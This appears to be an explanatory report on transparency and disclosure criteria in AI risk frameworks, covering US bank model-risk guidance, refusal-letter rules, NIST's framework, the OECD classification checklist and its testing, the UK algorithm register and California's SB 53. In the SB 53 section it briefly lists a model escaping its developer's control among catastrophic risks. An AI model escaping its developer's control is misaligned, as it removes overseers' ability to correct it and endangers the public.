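# Transparency and disclosure criteria in AI risk frameworks: model type, openness, third-party management and explanations for users

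## What these criteria ask, and who gets the answers

AI risk frameworks are sets of questions and rules that governments, regulators and companies use to judge what could go wrong with an AI system and who should do something about it. Most include criteria about what kind of model the system uses, what outsiders can learn about that model, who owns and runs it, and whether people can understand its results. Legislators have put such criteria into laws, bank supervisors into guidance for lenders, and researchers into indexes that score companies on what they publish. These versions differ largely in who is supposed to receive the information.

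### One refused loan

A large American bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a vendor and refuse a customer's loan application because the model's score is below the bank's pass mark. The bank's staff, its regulator and the customer can each find out different things about the model.

Bank staff who use a vendor's model see the application, the score and whatever documents came with the product, but they may never see the code. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued on April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methodology proprietary. They still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, validate the model, and keep comparing its predictions with what borrowers do. A bank may find it hard to understand data it does not receive. The guidance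 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The regulator's examiners can ask for the bank's records, such as its model inventory, validation reports and monitoring records. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November 4 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework to help examiners judge how banks use AI. (US agencies adopted "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence after an executive order published in October 2026.) The framework lists sixteen areas to examine, including vendor risk and documentation. It applies mostly to generative systems, which produce text or images, and agentic systems, which take actions.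 For ordinary scoring models, examiners use the older principles of model risk management. In both cases, examiners who work from the bank's files see no more of the vendor's code than the bank does.

US law on equal credit opportunity requires a bank to tell a customer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the bank refuses credit, it must also give its specific reasons or tell the customer of the right to ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, requires the reasons to be the principal ones and to be factors that the scoring system actually scored. The bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the customer.

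It also describes a way to pick them. The bank compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those borderline applicants average 40 points for length of residence, 35 for income and 20 for the age of their car, and the refused applicant scored 15, 33 and 18. The shortfalls are 25, 2 and 2, so the letter lists length of residence first. The letter may say only "length of residence", without adding that the residence was too short or by how many points. The bank must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even where the applicant may not see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

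The bank can get the 25-point shortfall, and it needs that figure (or needs the vendor to work it out) before it can write the letter. An examiner can get it by asking, but the rule on refusal letters does not entitle the customer to it. The vendor may be the only party that knows why it gave residence so many points.

### Five questions about a model

The facts in dispute in a case like this fall under five questions:

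1. Do outsiders know that the model exists, and is any information about it available?
2. What type of model is it: symbolic, statistical or hybrid?
3. What licence covers it: is it open-source, open-weight or proprietary?
4. Who runs it: the organisation that uses it, or a third party?
5. Can users understand its outputs?

These criteria come largely from OECD (2022), a checklist for classifying AI systems published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The checklist combines the third and fourth in a single criterion on rights in the model, and its only answers on the licence are "open-source or proprietary". Its first question is whether any information about the system's model is available. People can ask this only about systems they know exist, and some governments keep public registers of AI systems because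 people often don't know.

A **model** is the component that turns inputs into outputs. The bank's model takes facts about an applicant and returns a number. The **AI system** is the product around it, including the application form, the feed from a credit bureau, the pass mark and the program that writes the letters. Even with a sound model, the system will produce bad refusals if the feed supplies another person's debts or a manager sets the wrong pass mark, so information about the model alone may not reveal the fault.

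**Model type.** People write the rules of a symbolic model by hand: "refuse any applicant who is a minor" is a very small one. A statistical model learns from data. The vendor takes records of past loans and runs a training procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the model's predictions fit the record of who repaid. Those numbers are the model's weights. In the simplest scoring models the score is a weighted sum,

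S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w the weight that training gave it, and anyone who holds the weights can read off what each fact contributed. Large language models, which generate text, are statistical too, but they have billions of weights arranged in many layers, and nobody can read the reason for an answer off the list. A hybrid combines the two approaches, as when the bank refuses minors by rule and scores everyone else. The customer's letter then depends on which part did the refusing. If the rule did, CFPB requires the bank to name the specific factor that set it off.

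Institutions define "model" differently. Under the OECD's definition, the rule about minors is a symbolic model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies exclude deterministic, rule-based processes with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, so a bank could omit the rule and still give a complete and honest inventory of its models as those agencies define them. A model's type also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

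The vendor's credit model is proprietary, meaning its owner restricts access to the code or weights by licence, contract or secrecy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may withhold other components. Meta's Llama language models are open-weight, with conditions on use. An open-source model comes with the components and freedoms people need to use, study, modify and share it. Definitions differ on whether those components must include the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo language models along with the weights. A bank that has only a model's weights can run, test and alter the model but cannot inspect its training data.

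**Management.** A self-managed model runs under the control of the organisation that uses it. The bank installs it on its own servers and decides when to change it. A vendor hosts, updates and maintains a third-party managed model, so the bank sends each application to the vendor's servers and receives a score. This criterion is separate from licensing, because a bank can rent an open-weight model from a cloud company or run a proprietary one on its own machines. Control over updates matters most when somebody reviews a past decision. If the vendor replaced the model in June, staff can re-run a March refusal on the old version only if the vendor kept it.

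### What happened, how, and why

The fifth question, about understanding outputs, combines several properties that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats separately. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 26, 2023), distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show "what happened" in the system, explainability can show "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can show "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

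In the refused loan, transparency covers the record of which version of the model scored the application, when, from which inputs and with what result. Explainability, which NIST defines as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, covers the weighted sum, including the 25-point shortfall for residence. An interpretation would tell the customer that past borrowers who had recently moved missed more payments than others (if the vendor found this), and that the score is an estimate of the risk of default, not a judgment of their character.

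"How" and "why" are harder to separate from each other than from "what happened", and usage outside NIST varies. Many machine-learning researchers call a model interpretable when a person can follow its workings directly, which is closer to NIST's "how", or explainability. The distinction is still useful because a rule can require one property without the others. The CFPB's commentary on refusal letters says that a creditor need not describe "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. The letter must truthfully state which factors led to the refusal, but it may leave out almost everything that NIST would place under explainability and interpretability.

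NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). At the top of the web edition, NIST notes that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment; "SI" stands for super intelligence. The three-way distinction above comes from the 2023 text.

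### The audiences

Disclosure means giving specified information about a model to a named audience, and not every audience is entitled to the same information. The public gets what a company or agency posts openly, while a regulator can receive documents in confidence. Business customers include deployers, which use a system in their own work, as the bank does, and downstream providers, which build another company's model into their own systems. The credit vendor would be a downstream provider if its product ran on someone else's language model. Both kinds of customer rely on the provider, the company that develops or supplies the model or system, for most of what they know about it. Users, here the loan officers, operate the system. Affected people are those its outputs concern, such as the applicant, who may never use it.

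NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests that organisations document what end users, consumers, regulators and affected individuals can learn about a system's design, operation and limitations, and how current and accessible that information is. Naming these audiences helps organisations avoid assuming that an explanation for users also reaches the people affected. The OECD asks whether users can understand a system's outputs, and covers affected people in another part of the checklist. A bank whose loan officers see a breakdown of every score could truthfully answer yes to that question while telling the applicant almost nothing.

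More detail does not always help a given audience. The vendor's source code would be very useful to a specialist validating the model but would hardly help the applicant, who would learn more from the sentence "you have lived at your address for eight months, and most people we accept have been at theirs for over two years". NIST recommends matching information to the recipient's role and knowledge.

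### Reasons to ask and reasons to withhold

The most practical reason to ask for disclosure is to find errors. A customer refused a loan because of "length of residence" after twenty years at one address has good grounds to suspect that the bank used the wrong record. The factor's name alone is enough for the customer to challenge the decision, though the figure the bank held would help more. Staff and examiners look for errors that show up only across thousands of loans, so they need the model's track record more than any single explanation. NIST argues that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, that redress for a harmful output often depends on transparency, and that accountability requires it. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out whether the fault lay in the vendor's model, the bank's pass mark or the credit bureau's data. Without records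 of who decided what, the vendor, the bank and the bureau can each blame the others.

NIST bases these arguments on how organisations work and does not present them as measured effects. It also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. It claims only that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has those qualities.

Companies' first objection to disclosure is that it would expose trade secrets. A credit vendor's method is much of what it sells, and a competitor with the model's weights could copy the product. NIST concedes that transparency measures should take account of the need to protect proprietary information. The objection is strong when information would be published but much weaker when it would go only to a regulator bound by confidentiality, which is one reason to decide who will receive the information before debating what it should include.

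Security is a stronger reason to limit disclosure. NIST's list of common concerns includes the theft of models and training data through the interfaces that outside software uses to query a system, and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. Knowing a model's internals can help an attacker craft adversarial examples. Banks also worry that applicants who know how many points each answer earns will be tempted to give false ones. That is a reason to withhold the full table of points, but hardly a reason to avoid telling a customer which of their own details counted.

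The remaining reason is the work that disclosure takes. Someone has to write the documents, update them as the model changes and adapt them for readers as different as examiners and loan applicants. NIST asks that the resources this takes be weighed too. Some information that seems to be withheld was never recorded. For example, NIST advises developers to record where their training data came from, but a vendor that didn't has no such record to hand over, even to a regulator with full powers to demand it.

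## The OECD classification framework and how its questions fared in testing

The OECD developed its checklist in 2020 and 2021 with more than sixty experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The finished version, OECD (2022), has 37 criteria in five groups: the people a system affects, the economic setting it operates in, its data, its model (eleven criteria) and the tasks it performs. The OECD wrote it for policymakers, regulators and legislators who need to describe a particular system in a particular setting, such as a credit scorer at a bank, and acknowledges that it suits generic systems less well. The checklist does not cover how a company governs its systems or what it does to reduce their risks.

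### The model criteria and the reasons for them

The OECD asks whether detailed information, some information or no information about the model is available. It treats the answer as only a first indication of how transparent the system is. It does not define "detailed" or "some", or specify who must be able to get the information. If a vendor gives documents to banks under a confidentiality agreement, a bank employee filling in the checklist could truthfully answer "detailed" and a journalist "none". The OECD's summary table reduces the criterion to a yes-or-no question about whether any information is available, and the OECD's own experts answered that version.

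The OECD framework classifies model type as symbolic, statistical or hybrid. Its example of a symbolic model is a planning tool for a car engine manufacturer. Experts write down what each machine and team can do and how parts move between factories, and the company uses this model to simulate changes in demand.

The OECD asks about model type because of explainability, by which it means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. It holds that explainability depends mainly on a model's design, and that more complex models are harder to explain. People can often understand the parts of a rule-based model, so some kinds of error are fairly easy to find. The relationships inside a neural network, a statistical model with many layers of simple calculations, can be difficult or impossible for a person to follow.

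That is plausible, but the three types are a poor measure of complexity. The OECD's own list of machine-learning techniques runs from linear regression to deep neural networks, and every technique on it is statistical. A credit score that adds up ten weighted facts, which a clerk could check with a calculator, gets the same label as a language model with billions of weights. A planning tool with fifty thousand interacting rules would get the label that suggests easy explanation. The checklist has no criterion for a model's size, and the closest it comes is a question about whether the system contains one model or several.

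Even a simple design does little for the people affected if the vendor keeps the weights secret and the bank says nothing.

The criterion on rights, which covers both licensing and management, has four possible answers: self-managed open-source, third-party managed open-source, self-managed proprietary and third-party managed proprietary. The OECD borrows its idea of openness from software, where "open-source" means public code that anyone may copy, share and modify. A model with public weights and secret training data therefore has no obvious place among the four. Most criteria in the checklist come with a note on why they matter, but this one has only a remark that proprietary licensing aims to protect an organisation's source code.

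The OECD comes closer to justifying a related criterion, which covers who develops and maintains the model. Where a developer supplies many customers with one pre-trained model, the OECD expects the developer to be best placed to manage most of the risk. If a customer retrains or customises the model, much of the responsibility moves to the customer. With these facts, a regulator can at least identify whom to contact first.

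The remaining criterion is whether users have information that allows them to understand the model's outputs. The question mentions only users, but the OECD's explanation also includes making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system and enabling those affected by an outcome to understand and challenge it.

A box of suggestions for later work on risk contains more precise questions. One is whether anyone can identify the data that determined a decision. Another is whether two similar-looking cases verifiably lead to similar outcomes. A regulator could check this without seeing the model by submitting pairs of nearly identical loan applications. The OECD did not make either question a criterion.

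Five of the eleven model criteria, including the one on rights, are in curly braces. The braces mean "where objective and consistent information is available", so users may have to skip these questions. The OECD notes that information may be unavailable because the system is too new, the characteristic is too technical, or the information is a trade secret. How serious these obstacles are depends on who is answering. For example, a bank's staff can check their contract to see who hosts a vendor's model, but an outsider may have no way to find out.

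### Four worked classifications

The OECD's experts classified four systems themselves. One was a credit-scoring system. The others were AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself; LEAP, a product of the company Qlector that helps to run factories; and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which they considered as a tool for creative writing. Their answers on the model included these:

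| Question | Credit scoring | AlphaGo Zero | Factory system | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any information available about the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What type is it? | Hybrid | Hybrid | Hybrid | Statistical |
| What rights apply, and who manages it? | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Is there one model or several? | Yes | One model | Yes | One |
| Do users have information to understand outputs? | Context-dependent | Context-dependent | Context-dependent | Context-dependent |

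A regulator could use these answers to distinguish GPT-3 from the other three systems by type, but the answers on information, rights and user understanding would not distinguish any of the four. Other parts of the checklist distinguish the systems better. The experts rated autonomy as low for the credit scorer and GPT-3, medium for the factory system and high for AlphaGo Zero. They also judged that disrupting credit scoring would affect essential services and that disrupting AlphaGo Zero would not.

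The "yes" answer on information covers very different situations. GPT-3 had a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits. For credit scoring, it is unclear what the information could be, because the experts described a typical credit scorer rather than a particular product. If they had used the three-level version of the question, they would at least have had to choose between "some" and "detailed".

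The answer "proprietary" is incomplete because it leaves out who manages the model. A regulator who wants last year's records needs to know whether to ask the company that uses the system or the company that hosts it.

The "context-dependent" answers are more defensible, because what a loan officer can find out about a score varies from bank to bank. But the OECD intended the checklist for systems in a known context, and the experts had already chosen one for GPT-3. They could have asked what a novelist using GPT-3 can learn about why it produced a given sentence.

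Some of the answers do not fit the questions. For example, "yes" was given as an answer to whether a system has one model or several. The experts called GPT-3 statistical, but they chose data "augmented by human-encoded knowledge" for how it was built, an option the OECD describes as hybrid. They also placed the credit scorer under human language technologies. The consultation draft, OECD (2021), listed AlphaGo Zero's model as evolving through active interaction. The final report changed this to passive interaction, the OECD's term for learning from a stream of data that the system cannot affect. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing, so the draft's answer seems better.

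None of these slips is serious on its own, but they suggest that the model questions are difficult, because the people answering had spent two years on the framework and chose the systems themselves. The sample is also small, with only four examples, all of them proprietary. Including an open-source model, or one whose owner publishes nothing, would have produced more varied answers.

### A pilot with online workers

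The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested the framework while the OECD was still drafting it. CSET's *Testing Frameworks for the Classification of AI Systems* starts from the premise that a framework will be of little use to policymakers or the public unless people can understand it and use it to classify systems consistently and accurately.

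Between December 22, 2020 and January 8, 2021, CSET recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a shortened version of the framework. Thirty-eight people classified three systems each, for a total of 114 classifications. Many others did not finish. According to the preliminary notes on the pilot (OECD, 2021), 48% of all unfinished responses came from people who read the OECD framework and then stopped, either immediately or partway through a classification, compared with 10% from people who stopped after reading the other frameworks in the test.

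These are shares of the unfinished responses, so they do not show what proportion of all participants dropped out. The comparison is also uneven because an alternative framework had only two dimensions, though its users had five systems to classify. Still, the gap is large, and CSET took it as a sign that the instructions were unclear or otherwise discouraged people from finishing.

Participants who stayed did fairly well on questions about whether a system posed a risk to individuals, whether it performed a critical function, whether people or machines collected its data and, for most systems, how autonomously it acted. They did worse on who the end users were, how the data were structured, and whether the model acquired its capabilities from human knowledge, from data, or from data and its own experience. The last of these was the pilot's only question about the model.

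CSET had left out model type because it would have needed too much explanation, especially for non-technical users, and too much information about each system. The criterion then had five sub-dimensions, including the distinction between supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled examples. By June 2021 the OECD had reduced the criterion to a choice between symbolic, statistical and hybrid models. CSET's reasons for leaving it out therefore apply to a harder question than the one in the final framework, and they don't show whether ordinary users could answer the simpler one.

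More broadly, according to the notes, the details requested about data and models may not be worth the extra information people have to find and the loss of usability. CSET suggested moving some of these questions out of the classification and into a separate set to ask alongside it.

It was also unclear where a system begins and ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the practical consequences. Clearview AI, an American company, trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent faces. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law account for most of that outcome,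 but the dispute shows that the definition of the model can matter a great deal, since classifying only Clearview's algorithm would have left out the database of faces.

CSET later ran a larger test of four frameworks it had developed with partners including the US Department of Homeland Security. In two survey rounds, it collected over 1,800 classifications from more than 360 people. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), the report on that work, argues for a standard approach on the grounds that governments were already compiling inventories of AI systems and requiring risk assessments.

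### The public survey of June 2021

In June 2021 the OECD opened its draft to public consultation and asked readers to try it on a real system through an online survey, which it expected to take five to fifteen minutes. It received more than 850 responses, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of the seven systems offered, and the OECD based its analysis on those. Many of the people who finished had a professional interest in the subject. Those the OECD names include staff of ministries, statistical offices, universities and companies such as Philips and Mastercard. If anything, they should have found the questions easier than the average official would.

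The OECD measured consistency, meaning the share of respondents who gave the same answer. These are the results for the model criteria that bear on transparency, along with two others that the OECD analysed:

| Criterion | Possible answers | Average consistency | Uncertain or blank | In braces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 3 | 59% | 15% | No |
| How the model was built | 3 | 56% | 27% | No |
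| Generative or discriminative | 2 | 80% | 31% | Yes |
| Information availability | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Rights in the model | 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Transparency to users | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | No |

(A discriminative model sorts or predicts instead of producing new material.)

The OECD also graded the consistency of responses for each system as high, medium or low. With two possible answers, more than 75% of respondents had to agree for a high grade and more than 66% for a medium one. With three, the thresholds were 65% and 50%. For example, if 15 of 26 respondents classified a credit scorer's type as "hybrid" and 11 chose something else, agreement would be 58%, which is a medium grade.

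Some agreement will occur by chance, particularly in small groups. If seven people choose at random among three answers, at least four will pick the same one 52% of the time, which is enough for a medium grade. Seven people classified C-CORE, a system that looks for icebergs in satellite images. On the question of how the model was built, the three systems with high grades had seven, ten and twelve respondents, while the three with low grades had 26, 28 and 51. The systems differ in other ways too, so chance may not fully explain the pattern, but the high grades deserve less weight than the low ones.

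The same figures fit poorly with the OECD's conclusion that people answer more consistently about specific applications than about general ones. The OECD names credit scoring and AlphaGo Zero as specific applications, and both received low grades for how the model was built. Voice assistants, one of its examples of a general system, received a high grade for model type. The conclusion is about the checklist as a whole, however, and may well hold there.

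The braces also do not follow the test results closely. The OECD explains that it added them where answers were inconsistent, assuming that people needed in-depth knowledge of the application to respond. Yet the question about generative and discriminative models has braces despite 80% agreement, while the questions about model type and model building have none despite agreement below 60%. The number of blank or uncertain answers may have influenced the choice, but the question about model building, with 27% such answers, would then seem to qualify too. The absence of braces therefore does not mean that people can answer a question reliably, as the result for model type shows.

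The OECD reports no consistency figures for eight of the eleven model criteria. Three of these, information availability, rights and transparency to users, probably lack figures because they were not in the model section of the consultation draft. If so, the OECD added them after the survey, and nobody had tested them on the public when the final version came out. This does not explain every missing figure, because the draft did include, for example, the question of whether a model keeps learning while in use.

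A consistency score also doesn't measure accuracy, since respondents can agree on a wrong answer. Nor does it show whether respondents disagreed because they lacked information about the system or because they read the categories differently. The OECD favours the first explanation, concluding that classifying technical characteristics takes more information than is usually available about an AI system. But the experts' difficulties with GPT-3 suggest that the categories were part of the problem. One could separate the two explanations by giving half the respondents full technical documentation and checking whether their agreement improved, but the survey made no such comparison.

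### Risk scores, incident reports and later uses

A classification can be useful without measuring risk, but the OECD hoped from the beginning that this one would lead to a risk assessment. In the consultation draft, the OECD sketched how. Some characteristics, such as the potential to cause immediate physical harm, would by themselves keep a system out of the lowest risk level. Most others would push a cumulative score up or down. In its simplest form the score would be

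R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is +1 for a characteristic that points towards higher risk, −1 for one that points towards lower risk and 0 for a neutral one, and each w is the weight that policymakers choose to give it. They would also choose the highest score that still counts as low risk.

The draft's model characteristics for this score include transparency, explainability, robustness, reproducibility and whether the model changes during use, but not model type, licensing or management. Leaving out model type is sensible if it matters mainly as a clue to explainability, because scoring both would count the same thing twice. But no single model characteristic could rule out a low-risk rating, so a completely opaque model could still be placed in the lowest level if enough other characteristics counted in its favour.

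The OECD also promised in the draft that people could map a classification to a basic risk assessment without adding any information. This was not true for transparency, because the draft's classification had no question about it. By 2022 the OECD had added one and dropped the scoring table. It now said the classification could help assess risk once users combined it with information about governance and risk reduction.

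The OECD defends the framework's limits by saying that it set out to make something simple, and that a very accurate assessment might require in-depth information about a system that the average user does not have. This is a fair answer for some purposes. An official who wants a rough inventory of a ministry's systems can tolerate a few wrong labels, and a form that nobody finishes is useless. But the survey suggests that answers to the simplified questions about models were less reliable than one might expect. The OECD also treats the user's lack of information as fixed, when a regulator may have the power to demand what an ordinary user cannot find.

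The OECD kept even fewer questions about the model in its form for reporting incidents in which AI systems cause harm. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed the form for anyone to use, including the people harmed. They collected 88 candidate criteria, 15 of them about the model, from four sources: the classification framework, a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's portal on product recalls and its monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 more that they considered important, for a total of 29.

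Three of the 29 criteria belong to the model group, and all three are optional. The first covers incidents linked to the AI model, with space to explain how, and the second covers incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems. The third, "usage rights", offers more answers than the 2022 criterion, including fee-based, research only, non-commercial, restricted access and open source, but does not cover who manages the model. The form has no field for model type or for how much information is available. Transparency and explainability remain as labels that a reporter can attach to an incident from a list of AI principles.

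The seven mandatory fields are the incident's title, its description, the AI system's relation to it, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. None describes the model. This is practical because a customer who believes a bank wrongly refused a loan can describe what happened but is unlikely to know how the vendor built its model, so requiring that information would lose the report. The customer may also be unable to say whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which the form does require.

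The system's name and version are optional too, as are the names of the organisations that developed or deployed it. If customers of ten banks report similar refusals, and all ten banks use the same vendor's model, an analyst may not be able to connect the reports. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more fields mandatory. An authority that wanted to trace faults across companies would do well to start by requiring the name and version, at least from companies reporting on their own products.

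The OECD reported in 2022 that two British health bodies were adapting its classification framework to help sort new technologies for assessment. They were the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on whether treatments are worth their cost. In August 2026 the OECD still had the 2022 report on its website, with no mention of a revision, and still recommended it as a basis for registries, incident reporting and sector-specific rules.

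The OECD's newer work on transparency relies on companies to describe themselves. According to the OECD, the reporting framework it launched in February 2025 grew out of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on generative AI. The OECD has since streamlined the process, partly to help smaller firms. It accepts submissions at any time and invites organisations to update their reports every year, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Unlike the survey's respondents, these organisations can look up what type of model they use and on what terms, but they also have an interest in giving answers that make them look good.

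## Whether a model is known to exist: government registers and unreleased frontier models

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 governments used AI, but only three required agencies to list their uses. Another ten had a list that agencies could contribute to voluntarily. AI developers can also use a new model internally for months without announcing it.

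The UK requires its ministries to publish records of the tools they use on the public. California requires the largest AI developers to publish some information and give other information confidentially to a state office.

### The UK's register of algorithmic tools

The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) as a voluntary template in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires filings from ministries, non-ministerial departments such as the tax authority, and those arm's-length bodies (public agencies that run themselves day to day) that serve the public or routinely deal with it. Local councils and police forces may file voluntarily.

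A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. A ministry must therefore register a model that scores people's eligibility for benefits, but not one that forecasts how many people will claim them. The same handwriting recognition software is out of scope when it reads old archives but in scope when it reads application forms, because people with unusual handwriting might be disadvantaged. The duty to register begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage.

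The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public. In the second, the department names any outside supplier and explains its role, describes the model's design, inputs, outputs and training data, and says what the tool shows to officials and how they review it. The template also has fields for risks and for how a member of the public can appeal. Someone refused a benefit could learn from a good record that a scoring model exists, who built it and roughly what it considers, but the record would not explain their own score.

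Departments decide what to leave out by imagining a freedom of information request for the full record. If they would black out a detail in their reply, they can describe it more vaguely or mark the field as exempt. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record. The government expects such cases to be rare, but outsiders cannot check this. It is firmer about trade secrets. It says companies that sell tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and departments should make that clear when they invite bids.

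### One record, and the missing ones

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) examines a record that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published in 2022 for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The forces described the tool's purpose and data sources and listed 46 risk factors. They did not include an impact assessment, but promised one before deployment.

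By 2025 they had neither added it nor updated their plans. Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that the project was on hold. Anyone relying on the register would have thought DARAT was still being prepared for use. The form may be part of the reason, since users can search the government's *Algorithmic transparency records* by phase, from pre-deployment through pilot and production to retired, but there is no phase for paused projects.

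The forces did not have to file, because they are outside central government and the tool had not reached a pilot. If they had done only what the current rules require, the public would have no record of DARAT.

The register grew slowly. It held seven records in March 2024, according to Computer Weekly, and only eight of 32 bodies that answered a survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, said they always or usually complied. LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* reported that a parliamentary committee found 33 records in January 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gave a total of 125 by April 2026, and Das and Guha counted 133 that summer.

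The government says in *Working in the open* that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all their identified in-scope tools, which "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. This overstates the coverage, because the target included only tools that departments had themselves identified by March 2025. It excluded any tools they adopted later and all tools used by arm's-length bodies, including the prison service and the land registry.

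Outsiders have also found gaps in the register. *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports that many high-risk systems identified by British civil society groups were still missing from it. When Das and Guha compared the register with a European catalogue that listed 135 British systems, they could confirm only six that appeared in both.

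They warn that an unmatched entry is not always a missing record. The catalogue has its own scope and includes many pilots, and two bodies can describe the same tool in ways that are hard to match. They also count the British form among the registers with no field for risks, which is doubtful because Pi and colleagues describe British records that include impact assessments and measures to reduce risk. Even so, an overlap of six is hard to reconcile with complete coverage of the public sector.

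No outside body checks the records, and a department that files nothing faces no penalty. In 2022, a House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews and some form of penalty. Departments do have one practical incentive. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, departments seeking spending approval must explain how they are meeting the commitment. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". Her team had to draw up a plan for working with those teams.

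### California's SB 53

The British register covers government, so it would not list a model a company uses only in its own laboratory. China's register covers companies, and Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms in it by November 2025. Companies give regulators detailed security assessments before launch, while the public sees little more than a name, a category and a purpose. China's registration duty applies to services offered to the public, so it also leaves out models used only internally.

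California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the line. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

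| Disclosure | When it is due | Who must make it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Release report | By the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
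| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

In the framework, a company explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it protects its weights from theft, and how it handles risk from using its models internally. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

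The release report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require the detailed technical documentation that EU law does, and a company could comply without publishing the model's size or training data.

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, so readers should at least know that something is missing. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

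Outsiders can judge early compliance only from the public part of the scheme. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the Act took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The group could make the allegation because both the framework and the release were public, but it had no comparable way to check the summaries of internal risk.

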